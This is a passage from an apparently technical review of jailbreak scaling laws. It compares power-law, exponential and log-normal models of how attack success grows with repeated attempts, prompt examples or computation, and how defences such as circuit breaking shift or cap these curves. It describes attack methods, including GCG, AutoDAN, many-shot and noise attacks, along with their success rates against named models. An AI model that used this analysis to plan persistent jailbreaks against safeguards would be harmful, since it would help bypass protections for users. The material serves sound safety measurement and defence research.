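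The power law becomes more accurate as the number of attempts, N, grows. At 10 attempts, the formula 1.69N^(−0.4) gives a failure rate of 67%, while the exact rate is 59%. At 100 attempts it gives 26.8%, compared with an exact 26.4%, and by 1,000 the difference is negligible. Feng and colleagues correct for small numbers of attempts by replacing N with N + β + (α − 1)/2. Here the correction adds 3.7 to N, which brings the formula within 0.1 percentage points of the exact rate at 10 attempts.

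The power law must also end eventually, because a real test set is finite and has a hardest request. Once there are enough attempts that even this request is likely to be jailbroken, the average falls exponentially. In this example, the hardest of 159 requests would typically have a p of around one in a million, so the line could stay nearly straight well beyond the 10,000 attempts that Hughes and colleagues allowed.

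### The failure rate and −log(ASR)

Both theorems concern large budgets, at which the failure rate F and −log(ASR) nearly coincide. At smaller budgets they differ, because

−log(ASR) = −log(1 − F) = F + F²/2 + F³/3 + …

When F is 10%, −log(ASR) is about 5% larger than F, and when F is 50%, it is about 39% larger. So Feng and colleagues say that their failure-rate law matches the earlier formula when ASR is close to 1.

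The Beta example shows how this affects a measured exponent. The true exponent is 0.4, and the table gives the slope of each quantity on logarithmic axes.

| Range of budgets | Slope of the failure rate | Slope of −log(ASR) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 10 to 100 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

The line for −log(ASR) is much straighter at small budgets, but this is a coincidence of the parameters, and the theorem doesn't predict it. The line is also slightly too steep, so a fit between 10 and 1,000 attempts would give an exponent of about 0.45.

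Much of the jailbreak data lies in the range where −log(ASR) and the failure rate differ. For text attacks on Gemini 1.5 Pro, −log(ASR) followed a nearly straight line on log-log axes. But the failure rate fell only from 89% at 100 attempts to 50% at 10,000, and its slope on the same axes steepened from about 0.10 to 0.15, so it had clearly not settled into a power law.

When half the requests are still unbroken, the shape of the curve depends on the whole distribution of p, not just its tail. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the line for Gemini 1.5 Pro is straight. Of the six commercial models, only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Opus reached failure rates near or below 10% with text, and only towards the end of their runs.

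The distributions that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted point to the same problem. The researchers had to add a parameter for the largest p, because in most cases even the easiest task had a p of only about 1% or 10%. A power law can't emerge until the number of attempts is well above 1 divided by that largest p. If the easiest request has a p of 1%, 100 attempts are only enough to start breaking the easy requests.

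### Why there might be such a tail

The theorems show that a power law in the average implies a power-law tail in p, but they don't explain why p would have such a tail. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. People who build benchmarks deliberately include tasks of varied difficulty and avoid making them all too easy or all too hard. Researchers are also more likely to notice and publish a striking pattern such as a power law, so published curves may be unrepresentative. Both are conjectures, and the first explains a spread of difficulty better than it explains a power-law tail.

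In *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, Levi (2024) independently reached much the same explanation for mathematics and programming. Levi assumed that the chance of failure follows a Beta distribution and fitted the resulting formula to Brown and colleagues' curves. The parameter that sets the exponent was about 0.35. Levi also had to add a ceiling on the success rate to make the formula fit. A ceiling below 100% means that some tasks are never solved, so the failure rate approaches a fixed level instead of zero.

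The same work shows that a similar curve can arise even if every task is equally difficult, with the same p, when each further attempt adds less because it partly repeats earlier ones. Levi counts the i-th attempt as only i^(−κ) of an independent attempt, where κ is fitted to the data. If κ is 1, N attempts count as roughly log N independent ones. The failure rate is then proportional to (1 − p)^(log N), which equals N^(log(1 − p)), a power law whose exponent depends only on p.

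Both versions fitted the curves well, so a good fit alone can't show which mechanism is responsible. The experimental design supports variation in difficulty, because Brown and colleagues drew every solution separately from the same model and prompt, so earlier attempts could not influence later ones. Hughes and colleagues also found that requests kept a similar order of difficulty across repeated runs and across models, which would not happen if all requests were equally hard. Diminishing returns may matter more for attackers who build each attempt on the last.

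Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, adds a reason for the exponent to change as a model learns. Levi assigns each task a hidden "precision". The lower the precision, the more the correct answer varies from one draw to the next. An attempt succeeds if a randomly drawn answer falls close enough to the model's prediction. For a well-trained model, p on the hardest tasks is proportional to the square root of the precision. Levi assumes that the share of tasks with precision below t is proportional to t^(β/2), so the share with p below t is proportional to t^β. The theorem then gives an exponent of β.

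A poorly trained model also fails on tasks that aren't intrinsically hard, because its predictions are wrong. These errors add to the tail of hard tasks and make the curve less steep. As training data increases, the extra tail shrinks and the exponent rises until it reaches β, the limit set by the tasks themselves.

Levi found this pattern in simulations and in two small experiments. One used images that people had labelled inconsistently, and the other trained a small language model on a larger model's solutions to school mathematics problems. In both, the measured exponent rose with the amount of training data and then levelled off. The exponents for the Pythia models increase with model size, which is at least consistent with the idea.

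None of these experiments involved jailbreaks, where safety training is meant to make success less likely. Levi's theory also assumes a heavy tail of difficult tasks. It helps explain why exponents differ between models, but not why the tail should follow a power law.

### What carries over to other inputs

The derivation requires only that attempts are independent, that each request has a fixed p, and that the distribution of p across requests has a tail of the right shape. It applies equally to a spoken request, a picture or a mathematics problem, so it is unsurprising that such different settings produce similar curves. But success on a new type of input will follow a power law only if the tail has a suitable shape, which has to be measured.

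The exponent b carries over under a stricter condition, which is that the change of input or model scales every small p by the same factor. If each small p falls to a tenth of its former value, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same success rate. On logarithmic axes the curve moves sideways and keeps its slope, so a changes while b stays the same. If the change affects hard requests more than easy ones, or the reverse, b can change too.

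Brown and colleagues saw roughly this sideways shift when they compared models from the same family on the same tasks. The success curves had similar shapes but started to rise at different numbers of attempts. But the match can't be exact, because the exponents that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted nearly double from the smallest Pythia model to the largest.

The exponent therefore depends on the request set, attack, model and judge, all of which help determine p. Feng and colleagues likewise describe their fitted parameters as properties of the chosen requests and attack process, not universal constants. Even with the same attack, model and judge, whether the average follows a power law at all can depend on the choice of requests.

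In the Beta example, removing the easiest half of the requests would double the failure rate at large budgets but leave the exponent at 0.4. Removing the hardest eighth, roughly those with a p below 0.1%, would raise the success rate at 1,000 attempts from 89% to about 99%, and by 10,000 attempts the attack would have succeeded on practically every remaining request. Two teams could therefore test the same model with the same attack, and one would find a power law while the other found an exponential decline because its requests didn't include the hardest ones.

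## Later tests of the curve's shape

Two papers from 2026 report failure rates that eventually fall faster than a power law, but they disagree about why. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, 2026) found a power law for plain harmful requests but a partly exponential decline when they added a strong adversarial text to the prompt. Biroli (2026) found that the exponent keeps rising with the number of attempts, so no power law holds for long, and argued that the exponential decline is a side effect of testing on a limited number of requests.

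### Adding an exponential term

Halder and colleagues sampled many answers to the same prompt, with and without an adversarial text optimised to weaken refusals. They optimised the text with either GCG, which uses a model's gradients, or AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts. They call adding this text "prompt injection", though the term more often refers to attacks on AI agents. The prompt stayed the same between attempts, so the only randomness came from sampling the answers, whereas a Best-of-N attack also varies the input.

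Without an adversarial text, or with a weak one, failures followed a power law. With a strong one, the failure rate had the form

F(N) ≈ C N^(−v) e^(−uN)

where C, v and u are constants fitted to the data. The first factor is the familiar power law with exponent v, and the second is an exponential decline at rate u.

The local exponent is the steepness of the failure-rate curve on logarithmic axes at a given N. It is constant for a pure power law, but for this formula it is v + uN. If v is 0.3 and u is 0.001, the local exponent is 0.4 after 100 attempts, 1.3 after 1,000 and 10.3 after 10,000. The curve therefore looks like a power law at first and then drops steeply.

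#### The assumption about the safest requests

The formula follows from assumptions about the requests that are hardest to jailbreak. The chance that a single attempt gets a safe answer is s = 1 − p. Halder and colleagues assume that s can come arbitrarily close to a maximum of e^(−u). They also assume that the share of requests with s within a small fraction ε of that maximum is cε^v.

If u is zero, the maximum is 1, and some requests have a p arbitrarily close to zero. This is the power-law tail that Schaeffer and colleagues had already linked to a power law in the average. If u is positive, p is at least 1 − e^(−u), or roughly u when u is small, so even the safest request gets a harmful answer at least that often.

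To derive the formula, write s = e^(−u)(1 − ε) for each request. The chance that N attempts all fail is

s^N = e^(−uN)(1 − ε)^N

The factor e^(−uN) is the same for every request, so it comes out of the average. The average of (1 − ε)^N is the same integral as in the power-law case and approaches cΓ(v + 1)N^(−v). Multiplying the two gives

F(N) ≈ cΓ(v + 1) N^(−v) e^(−uN)

for large N. The earlier example in which p was spread evenly between 1% and 100% fits this formula, with v = 1 and u ≈ 0.01.

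Halder and colleagues also built a simplified model of text generation to explain why a strong attack might create such a floor. They based it on spin glasses, which are magnetic materials with many competing stable states. In the model, an answer is a string of binary choices, and likely answers fall into clusters, some of which they label unsafe. The adversarial text acts like a magnetic field that pulls answers towards the unsafe clusters. Some prompts remain almost perfectly safe when the field is weak, which gives a power law. When the field is strong, every prompt keeps some chance of an unsafe answer, which gives the exponential term. This shows that a floor is possible in principle, but a model with only two possible tokens can't show that real language models have one.

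#### A stronger and a weaker model

The curve's shape depended on the strength of the model as well as the attack. Under adversarial prompts, the curve on logarithmic axes stayed approximately straight for an OpenAI model that Halder and colleagues list as GPT-Turbo-4.5, but bent well away from a straight line for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They conclude that the power law persists for stronger models and that weaker ones can fail much faster. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* reports broadly consistent behaviour across models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, both attack algorithms, and harmful requests from the HarmBench and AdvBench collections.

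A weaker attack on the stronger model may also help explain the contrast between the two. GCG needs a model's gradients, which OpenAI doesn't provide, so an attacker would normally have to optimise the text on an open model and hope that it works on OpenAI's. Even a straight line can't establish that u is zero. If u were 1 in 100,000, a test with 1,000 attempts would show almost no bend, because uN would only reach 0.01.

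### An exponent that keeps rising

Biroli starts from the idea that a model must cross a barrier to produce a harmful answer. Part of the barrier belongs to the request and is the same on every attempt. The rest changes at random with each augmentation. The chance that one answer is harmful is

e^(−α − η/T)

capped at 1, where α is the fixed part, η is the random part and T is the temperature. Biroli assumes that α follows a bell curve across requests, while η follows an exponential distribution whose average size differs between requests. Five numbers are enough to describe a model under a given attack.

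This affects the shape of ASR@N only through the distribution of p across requests. Averaging over augmentations gives each request a single p, and −log p is approximately normally distributed, so p is approximately *log-normal*.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, Biroli's fit implies a median p of about 1.2%, and one standard deviation is a factor of about 6 in either direction. About 45% of requests would have a p below 1%, 8% below 0.1%, and 0.3% below 0.01%. The share falls sixfold when the threshold drops from 1% to 0.1%, and 25-fold when it drops from 0.1% to 0.01%. A power-law tail would shrink by the same factor each time, so a log-normal distribution has far fewer extremely hard requests than a power law would.

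With μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of −log p, the local exponent at very large N is approximately

(log N − μ)/σ²

The curve's slope on log-log axes grows with log N and never levels off. It rises quickly when the spread of difficulty is narrow, but a wide spread can slow the rise so much that the curve looks like a power law.

Part of this spread comes from safety training. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which was not trained to follow instructions or refuse requests, had a median p of about 49%, and one standard deviation was a factor of only 1.4.

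#### The experiments

Biroli tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The main results come from two Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and 400 AdvBench requests. For each request, Biroli made 100 augmentations, drew 300 answers to each and fitted the five numbers. Biroli then ran a separate attack on the same request, with 10,000 augmentations and one answer to each.

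Most of these augmentations added random noise to the numbers that represent the request inside the model. This requires access to the model's internals, unlike the text changes in the original Best-of-N experiments. Biroli chose each model's noise level so that the median p was between 1% and 5%.

Granite Guardian, a small safety model from IBM, and the classifier that came with HarmBench graded the answers. For the smaller Qwen model, Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of answers as harmful and the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%. A human audit found that most of Granite Guardian's flags were wrong.

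With Granite's grades, the local exponent for the smaller model rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. This rise does not by itself rule out a power law, because the exponent of the failure rate starts low and rises even when the tail of p is an exact power law. In the earlier Beta example, it rose from 0.19 to 0.40 and then levelled off, so the exponent's behaviour at large budgets matters more than its initial rise.

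The larger model gives better evidence on this. No single request accounted for more than half of its failure rate at any budget up to 5,000 attempts, so the results don't depend on one unusually hard request. Its local exponents were:

| Budget (N) | Granite grades | HarmBench grades | Biroli's curve for HarmBench grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
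| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

There is no sign of the rise levelling off. Some of it comes from using the failure rate instead of −log(ASR), the quantity in the original formula. With −log(ASR), the Granite exponents would rise less, but still clearly, from roughly 0.55 to 0.9. Biroli also fitted the original formula to the first 100 attempts and calculated the failure-rate exponents it implies. These stay between 0.13 and 0.28, well below the measured 0.65.

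The log-normal doesn't fit exactly either. With the mean and spread that Biroli fitted to Granite's grades, it implies an exponent of about 1.2 at 3,000 attempts, but the measured value was 0.89. Few requests remained unbroken by then, so chance may explain part of the gap. This evidence suggests that Granite's true curve bends, though perhaps less than a log-normal.

#### Why the 2024 lines looked straight

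How sharply the curve bends depends on the attack. When Biroli used text changes like those of Hughes and colleagues on the smaller Qwen model, the standard deviation of −log p was 1.25, compared with 0.55 for the main noise attack. These values imply local exponents at 100 attempts of about 0.7 and 2.4, respectively. Weaker noise also gave a wider spread. Biroli's most dramatic result therefore comes from conditions that make the bend unusually sharp. The run with text changes stopped at 100 augmentations, so nobody has checked the log-normal against text attacks at 10,000 augmentations.

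The published results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet allow a rough check of the log-normal against the power law. The text attack succeeded on 41% of requests after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. A log-normal that matches those two values has a standard deviation of about 4.4, more than twice that of any model in Biroli's main set of fits. After 1,000 attempts, the log-normal gives a success rate of 61%, the power law gives 62%, and the measured rate was 63%. The log-normal also implies that the slope of −log(ASR) rises from 0.25 to 0.30 over this range, but the measured slope fell from 0.28 to 0.27.

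The same calculation underestimates the success rate at 1,000 attempts for all six commercial models in that study, by 1 to 3 percentage points. The 2024 data therefore fit a power law slightly better, but reshuffling runs that had ended at their first success could have distorted the curves by a similar amount.

The fitting method can also hide a bend in the curve. Schaeffer and colleagues chose a and b to minimise the squared error in −log(ASR). For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that quantity is 0.89 at 100 attempts and 0.25 at 10,000, so the same percentage error counts about 13 times as much at 100 attempts. The fitted exponents therefore mostly describe the early part of the curve.

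### Which curve extrapolates best

Biroli compared three forecasts of the failure rate for budgets above 100 and up to 10,000 augmentations, all fitted to results for at most 100. The forecasts used Biroli's own curve, the Beta distribution proposed by Feng and colleagues, and a plain power law. The table gives the typical factor by which each forecast missed the measured rate, converted from Biroli's average errors on a logarithmic scale. A value of 1 would be perfect, and 2 means the forecast was typically double or half the measured rate.

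| Model and judge | Biroli's curve | Beta | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, Granite | 1.22 | 1.64 | 20 |
| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 1.04 | 1.55 | 2.62 |
| Qwen 3B, both judges agree | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.72 |
| Qwen 7B, Granite | 1.23 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Qwen 7B, HarmBench | 1.07 | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| Qwen 7B, both judges agree | 1.05 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Biroli's curve was the most accurate in every row. The Beta clearly beat the power law on the smaller model but not on the larger one. Since the measured exponent rises with N, a power law fitted to small budgets will generally predict too many failed attacks at large ones and make a model look safer than it is.

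The factor-of-20 error matters less than its size suggests. For the smaller model under Granite's grades, the forecasts from Biroli's curve and the Beta were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. Beyond that, the failure rate was below 0.1%, or less than half a request out of 400, and the forecasts that went wrong were wrong only about how close to zero it was. The results with HarmBench's grades are more informative about requests that an attacker might realistically fail to break.

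Describing this as extrapolation from 100 to 10,000 can also mislead, because Biroli drew 300 answers to each of the 100 augmentations. That is 30,000 answers per request, three times as many as in the run being predicted. The extra answers help to measure how p varies within and between requests. The comparison is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but it doesn't show that 100 ordinary attempts would be enough for such accurate forecasts.

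Biroli's curve also did well on requests left out of the fit. Biroli repeatedly fitted it to a random half of the 400 requests and predicted the failure rate for the other half. With the two stricter sets of grades, its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.05 to 1.16, compared with 1.27 to 1.61 for the Beta. With Granite's grades on the smaller model, both did badly, with errors of about a factor of 3 and 4, because one or two requests determined the end of each curve.

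The result was less decisive on a different set of 200 requests, from HarmBench. With Granite's grades, Biroli's curve was typically off by a factor of about 1.3, the Beta by about 1.5 and the power law by about 6. Under the stricter grades, 86 or 135 of the requests, depending on which were used, remained unbroken after 1,950 attempts, and all the methods came within about 10% of the measured failure rate. A test of this size can hardly distinguish the candidate curves when the attack fails on so many requests.

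### The effect of a limited test set

Biroli objects that the exponential term would appear in any finite test set, whatever the distribution of p in the wider population of requests. Once only the hardest request is likely to be unbroken, the average failure rate is that request's failure rate divided by the number of requests, so it falls exponentially with the number of attempts.

A small example shows this. Take 15 requests, of which eight have a p of 10%, four have 1%, two have 0.1% and one has 0.01%. The average failure rate is a sum of four exponentials:

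F(N) = (8 × 0.9^N + 4 × 0.99^N + 2 × 0.999^N + 0.9999^N)/15

Now compare it with the unlimited set from the earlier example, in which the same pattern continues and the exponent is 0.30.

| Budget (N) | Failure rate, unlimited set | Failure rate, 15 requests | Average exponent since previous row, 15 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 63% | – |
| 100 | 33% | 28% | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 11% | 0.41 |
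| 10,000 | 8% | 2.5% | 0.65 |
| 100,000 | 4% | 0.0003% | 3.9 |

Up to 1,000 attempts, the two sets look similar. By 10,000, almost all of the remaining failure rate comes from the one request with a p of 0.01%, and by 100,000 even that request has almost certainly succeeded. Fitting Halder and colleagues' formula to the 15 requests would give a positive u, although the population they were drawn from has no floor.

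The exponent also rises before the final drop, so a limited test set could produce apparent gradual drift like Biroli's as well as an apparent exponential like Halder's. That makes the check on the larger Qwen model important, because many requests were still contributing to its failure rate while the exponent rose.

For the smaller Qwen model under Granite's grades, Biroli estimated that the hardest of the 400 requests would start to dominate the curve at around 111 attempts. The local exponent rose from about 2 to about 100 after that point. Biroli also drew random subsets of the requests and found that the exponential part began later in larger subsets, as the finite-set explanation predicts. Under HarmBench's grades, the hardest request would start to dominate only beyond 10,000 attempts, at about 20,000 according to the fitted curve. Much of the early exponential decline under Granite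 probably came from judging errors, because the audit suggests that nearly all of Granite's flags on the hardest requests were false alarms.

#### What remains of Halder's result

This objection doesn't affect the theorem, which Halder and colleagues proved for any population of requests in which p has a floor with a power-law tail above it. Biroli's log-normal doesn't meet this condition, because p can come arbitrarily close to zero but the share of very small values shrinks faster than any power of p. The two results differ because they start from different assumptions about the hardest requests.

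The inference from the measured curves is much weaker. A strong adversarial text raises p for most requests, perhaps including the hardest one. If the hardest request breaks within the attempt budget, the curve turns exponential. Without the text, that request may have a p of 1 in a million, so its exponential decline would appear only after far more attempts than the test allows. A limited set of requests could therefore produce both of Halder and colleagues' curves without any floor in the wider population, and could also explain why the weaker model's curve bent and the stronger model's didn't.

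Schaeffer and colleagues list Llama 3 8B as an exception to the power law in the 2024 data. This could again mean either that the per-attempt success rate had a real floor for this model or that none of the 159 requests was hard enough.

However, Biroli hasn't shown that the floor is absent, and says only that the exponential is "consistent with" a limited test set. The subset test used noise attacks, not GCG or AutoDAN. Optimised text that pushes a model strongly towards compliance might really leave no request completely safe, especially if the model is small.

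A larger set of requests could settle the question. As the set grows, the fitted u should stay about the same if the floor is real, but shrink if the floor comes from the hardest request in the set. With a tail exponent of 0.3, doubling the number of requests would typically make the hardest one ten times harder and cut u to a tenth. Halder and colleagues' article dates from June 2026, before Biroli's paper, and they do not appear to have published a reply as of early December.

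### Measuring effort by computation

*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) fits curves to jailbreak success as a function of computation rather than the number of attempts. It counts computation in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs. The paper compares four kinds of attack, which optimise a prompt directly, ask a model to refine it, select from many samples, or evolve it with a genetic algorithm.

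They described the results with a saturating exponential. In its simplest form this is

S = L(1 − e^(−kC))

where S is success, C is computation, L is a ceiling and k sets the speed. Each additional unit of computation closes the same proportion of the remaining gap to the ceiling. Under the power law for ASR@N, by contrast, closing a fixed proportion of the gap to 100% takes ever more attempts, and there is no lower ceiling.

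Wang and colleagues found that prompting attacks, such as self-refinement, tended to use computation more efficiently than optimisation attacks, and that misinformation was typically easier to elicit than other kinds of harm.

These curves do not directly test whether success follows a power law in the number of attempts. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues note that the computation used by attack strategies can vary by orders of magnitude, so a success rate at a fixed number of attempts can hide how much computation an attack took. An attack that refines its prompt also learns from earlier attempts, so its chance of success on a given request changes as it proceeds. The derivation of the power law assumes that this chance stays fixed.

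The sampling attack comes closest to a direct test, because computation is roughly proportional to N if every sample uses about the same amount. But Wang and colleagues fitted the saturating curve to an attack success score, which may not equal the share of requests broken at least once. Even if it did, a curve with a ceiling can closely match a power law over a limited range. The two curves would diverge only at larger amounts of computation, where the ceiling implies that some requests never break.

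### Adding examples to a prompt

An older power law for jailbreaks concerns the number of examples in a single prompt. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills the prompt with an invented conversation in which an assistant repeatedly complies with harmful requests, then adds the real request at the end. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) tested this on models including Claude 2.0, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. On some tasks, the attack never worked against Claude 2.0 with five examples but worked consistently with 256.

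Their formula was

−E[log P] = Cn^(−α) + K

where n is the number of examples, P is the probability of a particular harmful answer, E is an average over requests, and C, α and K are fitted constants. When K is zero, this is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents. Safety training reduced the chance of a harmful answer when the prompt contained no examples, but it didn't reduce the exponent, so an attacker could still succeed with a longer prompt.

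The left-hand side resembles −log(ASR@N) but differs in two ways. P is the probability that the model produces one specific text, and it may be tiny even when the model is very likely to give some harmful answer. The formula also averages the negative logarithms over requests, while −log(ASR@N) takes the negative logarithm after averaging, so a single very hard request affects the formula's result much more. For two requests with success probabilities of 100% and 0.01%, averaging the negative logarithms gives 4.6, while taking the negative logarithm of the average gives 0.69.

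Adding examples (n) raises the per-attempt success probability p, while adding attempts (N) gives the attacker more chances at the same p. A power law in one therefore doesn't imply a power law in the other.

Formulas other than a power law also fit the effect of examples in a prompt. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, treated each example as evidence about what the model is supposed to do. Their formula was as accurate as existing ones in experiments with GPT-2 models. It also predicted when examples would bring back behaviour that safety training had suppressed.

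In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to models that accept both images and text. They treat a model as having a safe mode and a harmful mode, with each harmful example adding evidence for the harmful one. This leads to a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Their fitted curve depends on the number of harmful examples, their share of the prompt, the strength of the attack and the variety of topics.

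Increasing the number of examples from zero to 12 raised the success rate of image attacks from 16% to 52% on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and from 20% to 56% on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to some combinations of the four inputs and used it to predict the success rate for others, with an average error of 3.1 percentage points.

The success rate follows the sigmoid less closely when plotted against the number of examples alone. If every example added equal evidence, each would raise the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), by the same amount. For image attacks on GPT-5.4, the first four examples raised the log-odds of the overall success rate by about 1.0, the next four by 0.46 and the last four by 0.31, so the first few examples seem to matter most.

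These experiments measure ASR@1, the share of harmful requests that succeed with one prompt and one answer. To test the power law in N, researchers would have to keep the examples fixed and attempt each request many times. The number of examples would then affect the typical p, while the shape of ASR@N would depend on how much p still varied between requests.

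## What different defences do to the curve

A defence can make each attempt less likely to succeed, or it can limit the number of attempts. If it lowers the per-attempt probability, p, its effect on a persistent attacker depends on which requests it protects most. A test with one attempt per request can't show this.

### Four possible effects

Suppose that without the defence, the failure rate at large budgets is roughly KN^(−b), where K is a constant, and that the defence divides every p by the same number, c. A request with a small p survives N attempts with a probability of about e^(−pN), so dividing p by c has the same effect as dividing N by c. The failure rate becomes

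F(N/c) ≈ K(N/c)^(−b) = c^b × KN^(−b)

This is a *shift*, which moves the curve sideways without changing the exponent. The attacker needs c times as many attempts, but at a given large budget the attacker's failure rate rises only by a factor of c^b. With an exponent of 0.4 and c = 10, that factor is about 2.5.

In the earlier Beta example, a defence that divided every p by ten would cut the success rate from 9.1% to 0.9% on the first attempt, but only from 89% to 74% after 1,000 attempts. The defence would therefore stop 90% of otherwise successful attacks in a single-attempt test and less than a fifth of them in a test with 1,000 attempts.

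Several independent defences can shift the curve a long way, because each one divides p again. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) calculates that the number of attacks needed grows exponentially with the number of defences. If ten independent defences each missed 43% of attacks, a rate used in one of its examples, together they would divide p by about 4,600. But if two classifiers miss the same disguised requests, the second adds little protection.

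A defence can instead lower the exponent, if it reduces p by a larger factor for requests that were already hard. Suppose it squares every p, so that 10% becomes 1% and 1% becomes 0.01%. A request now has a p below t if its old p was below √t. The share of such requests is therefore proportional to t^(b/2) rather than t^b, which thickens the hard tail and halves the exponent. If the exponent falls from 0.4 to 0.2, an attacker needs 32 times as many attempts to halve the failure rate, up from 5.7 times as many.

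Biroli draws a similar distinction for a log-normal distribution of p. Lowering the median p shifts the curve, while widening the spread flattens it. A wider spread helps the defender at large budgets but hurts at small ones, because it creates more very easy requests as well as more very hard ones. For example, suppose two models have a median p of 1%, but one standard deviation is a factor of 2.7 for the first and 7.4 for the second. After 10 attempts, the attack has succeeded on about 14% of requests for the first model and 23% for the second. After 1,000, it has succeeded on about 98% and 89%.

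Ordinary safety training seems to have both effects, judging by Biroli's fits for the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

A defence could also make some requests impossible to jailbreak. If a share z of requests has a p of zero and the defence leaves the others unchanged, the failure rate is

z + (1 − z)F(N)

ASR@N has a ceiling of 1 − z. This is the only one of the four effects that protects a request from an attacker with unlimited attempts.

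Finally, a limit on queries or accounts doesn't change the curve, but stops the attacker partway along it. An attacker who opens ten accounts gets ten times as many attempts, which cuts the failure rate to about 40% of what it was if the exponent is 0.4.

Limits also work well together with a shift, because the success rate depends on N/c, and a limit caps N while a shift raises c. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports that automated attacks on classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI succeeded after hundreds of thousands of queries. Strict account limits could prevent an attacker from making that many.

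### Why a ceiling can look like a low exponent

At small budgets, a request with a p of zero looks like one with a p of 1 in 100,000, because both almost always fail. A set with some impossible requests can therefore produce nearly the same curve as a set with many very hard ones.

The table compares two hypothetical defences. The first takes the earlier Beta set, with an exponent of 0.4, and makes 30% of its requests impossible to jailbreak. Under the second, every request can still be jailbroken, but p has a Beta distribution with α = 0.18 and β = 2.25, so the exponent is 0.18.

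| Budget (N) | ASR@N with a ceiling of 70% | ASR@N with an exponent of 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 7% |
| 10 | 28% | 28% |
| 30 | 41% | 40% |
| 100 | 52% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 67% | 79% |
| 100,000 | 69% | 86% |

Up to 100 attempts, the curves differ by about one percentage point. At 1,000 they are 5 points apart, but the sampling error in a test with 159 requests is about 4 points, so this gap could easily be chance. A developer who stopped testing at 1,000 attempts might conclude that nearly 40% of requests were safe, but under the second defence an attacker with 100,000 attempts could break more than half of those.

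### Circuit breakers and Cygnet

*Circuit breaking* is a type of training that disrupts the internal representations a model uses when it produces harmful text. Hughes and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 8B with this defence. After 10,000 text attempts, the success rate was 52%, compared with 94% for the ordinary model.

Circuit breaking raised the attack's failure rate from 6% to 48%, a large improvement, though the attack still broke about half the requests. If this were a pure shift and the exponent were 0.4, circuit breaking would have divided every p by about 180, or by about 360 if we use −log(ASR) instead of the failure rate.

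Circuit breaking probably does more than shift the curve. In an online discussion of the results, the researchers said that it also changed the exponent a little compared with Llama 3. But that comparison is shaky, because human review had flattened the end of the Llama 3 curve by rejecting some apparent successes.

Circuit breaking also changed which requests were hard, since the circuit-broken model had weaker rank correlations with other models. Dividing every p by the same number would have kept the requests in the same order. Ties among unbroken requests are unlikely to explain the weaker correlations, because Gemini 1.5 Pro had about as many unbroken requests and Hughes and colleagues don't report it as an exception.

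But a defence can change the order of requests by difficulty without changing the exponent. Suppose it divides each request's p by a different factor, c, that is unrelated to how hard the request was before. The new failure rate is then the average of F(N/c) over all the factors. F(N/c) is proportional to N^(−b) for each c, so the average is too, provided that the factors don't vary too wildly. The correlations therefore show that circuit breaking protected some requests much more than others, but they reveal little about the slope.

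Hughes and colleagues also attacked Cygnet, a commercial system from the security company Gray Swan that combines circuit breaking with undisclosed defences. They reached a 67% success rate, but only after tuning the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request. They did no such tuning when attacking the circuit-breaking version of Llama, so Cygnet's higher rate doesn't mean its defences were weaker. A single success rate is also not enough to tell whether the extra defences shifted the curve, lowered its exponent or imposed a ceiling.

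### Reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, which gives them a chance to notice the real purpose of a disguised request. In the same online discussion, the researchers reported a 69.2% success rate after 3,000 attempts against o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. The rate for GPT-4o mini was closer to 90%.

The researchers described o1-mini's curve as similar to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The one figure they gave for o1-mini is consistent with this, since the two-point curve for Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives 71% at 3,000 attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's exponent is about 0.28 and GPT-4o mini's is above 0.4, so o1-mini's curve may also be flatter than GPT-4o mini's. But the researchers did not fit a line for o1-mini, and it differs from GPT-4o mini in more than reasoning, so this is weak evidence that reasoning lowers the exponent.

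The attack also got past o1, but the abstract of the conference version gives no success rate for it. Later research has found that longer reasoning can make models more robust, but a lower success rate at one budget could result from any of the three changes to p. To tell which, researchers would have to repeat a long run of attempts on one model at several reasoning lengths.

### Classifiers and self-checks

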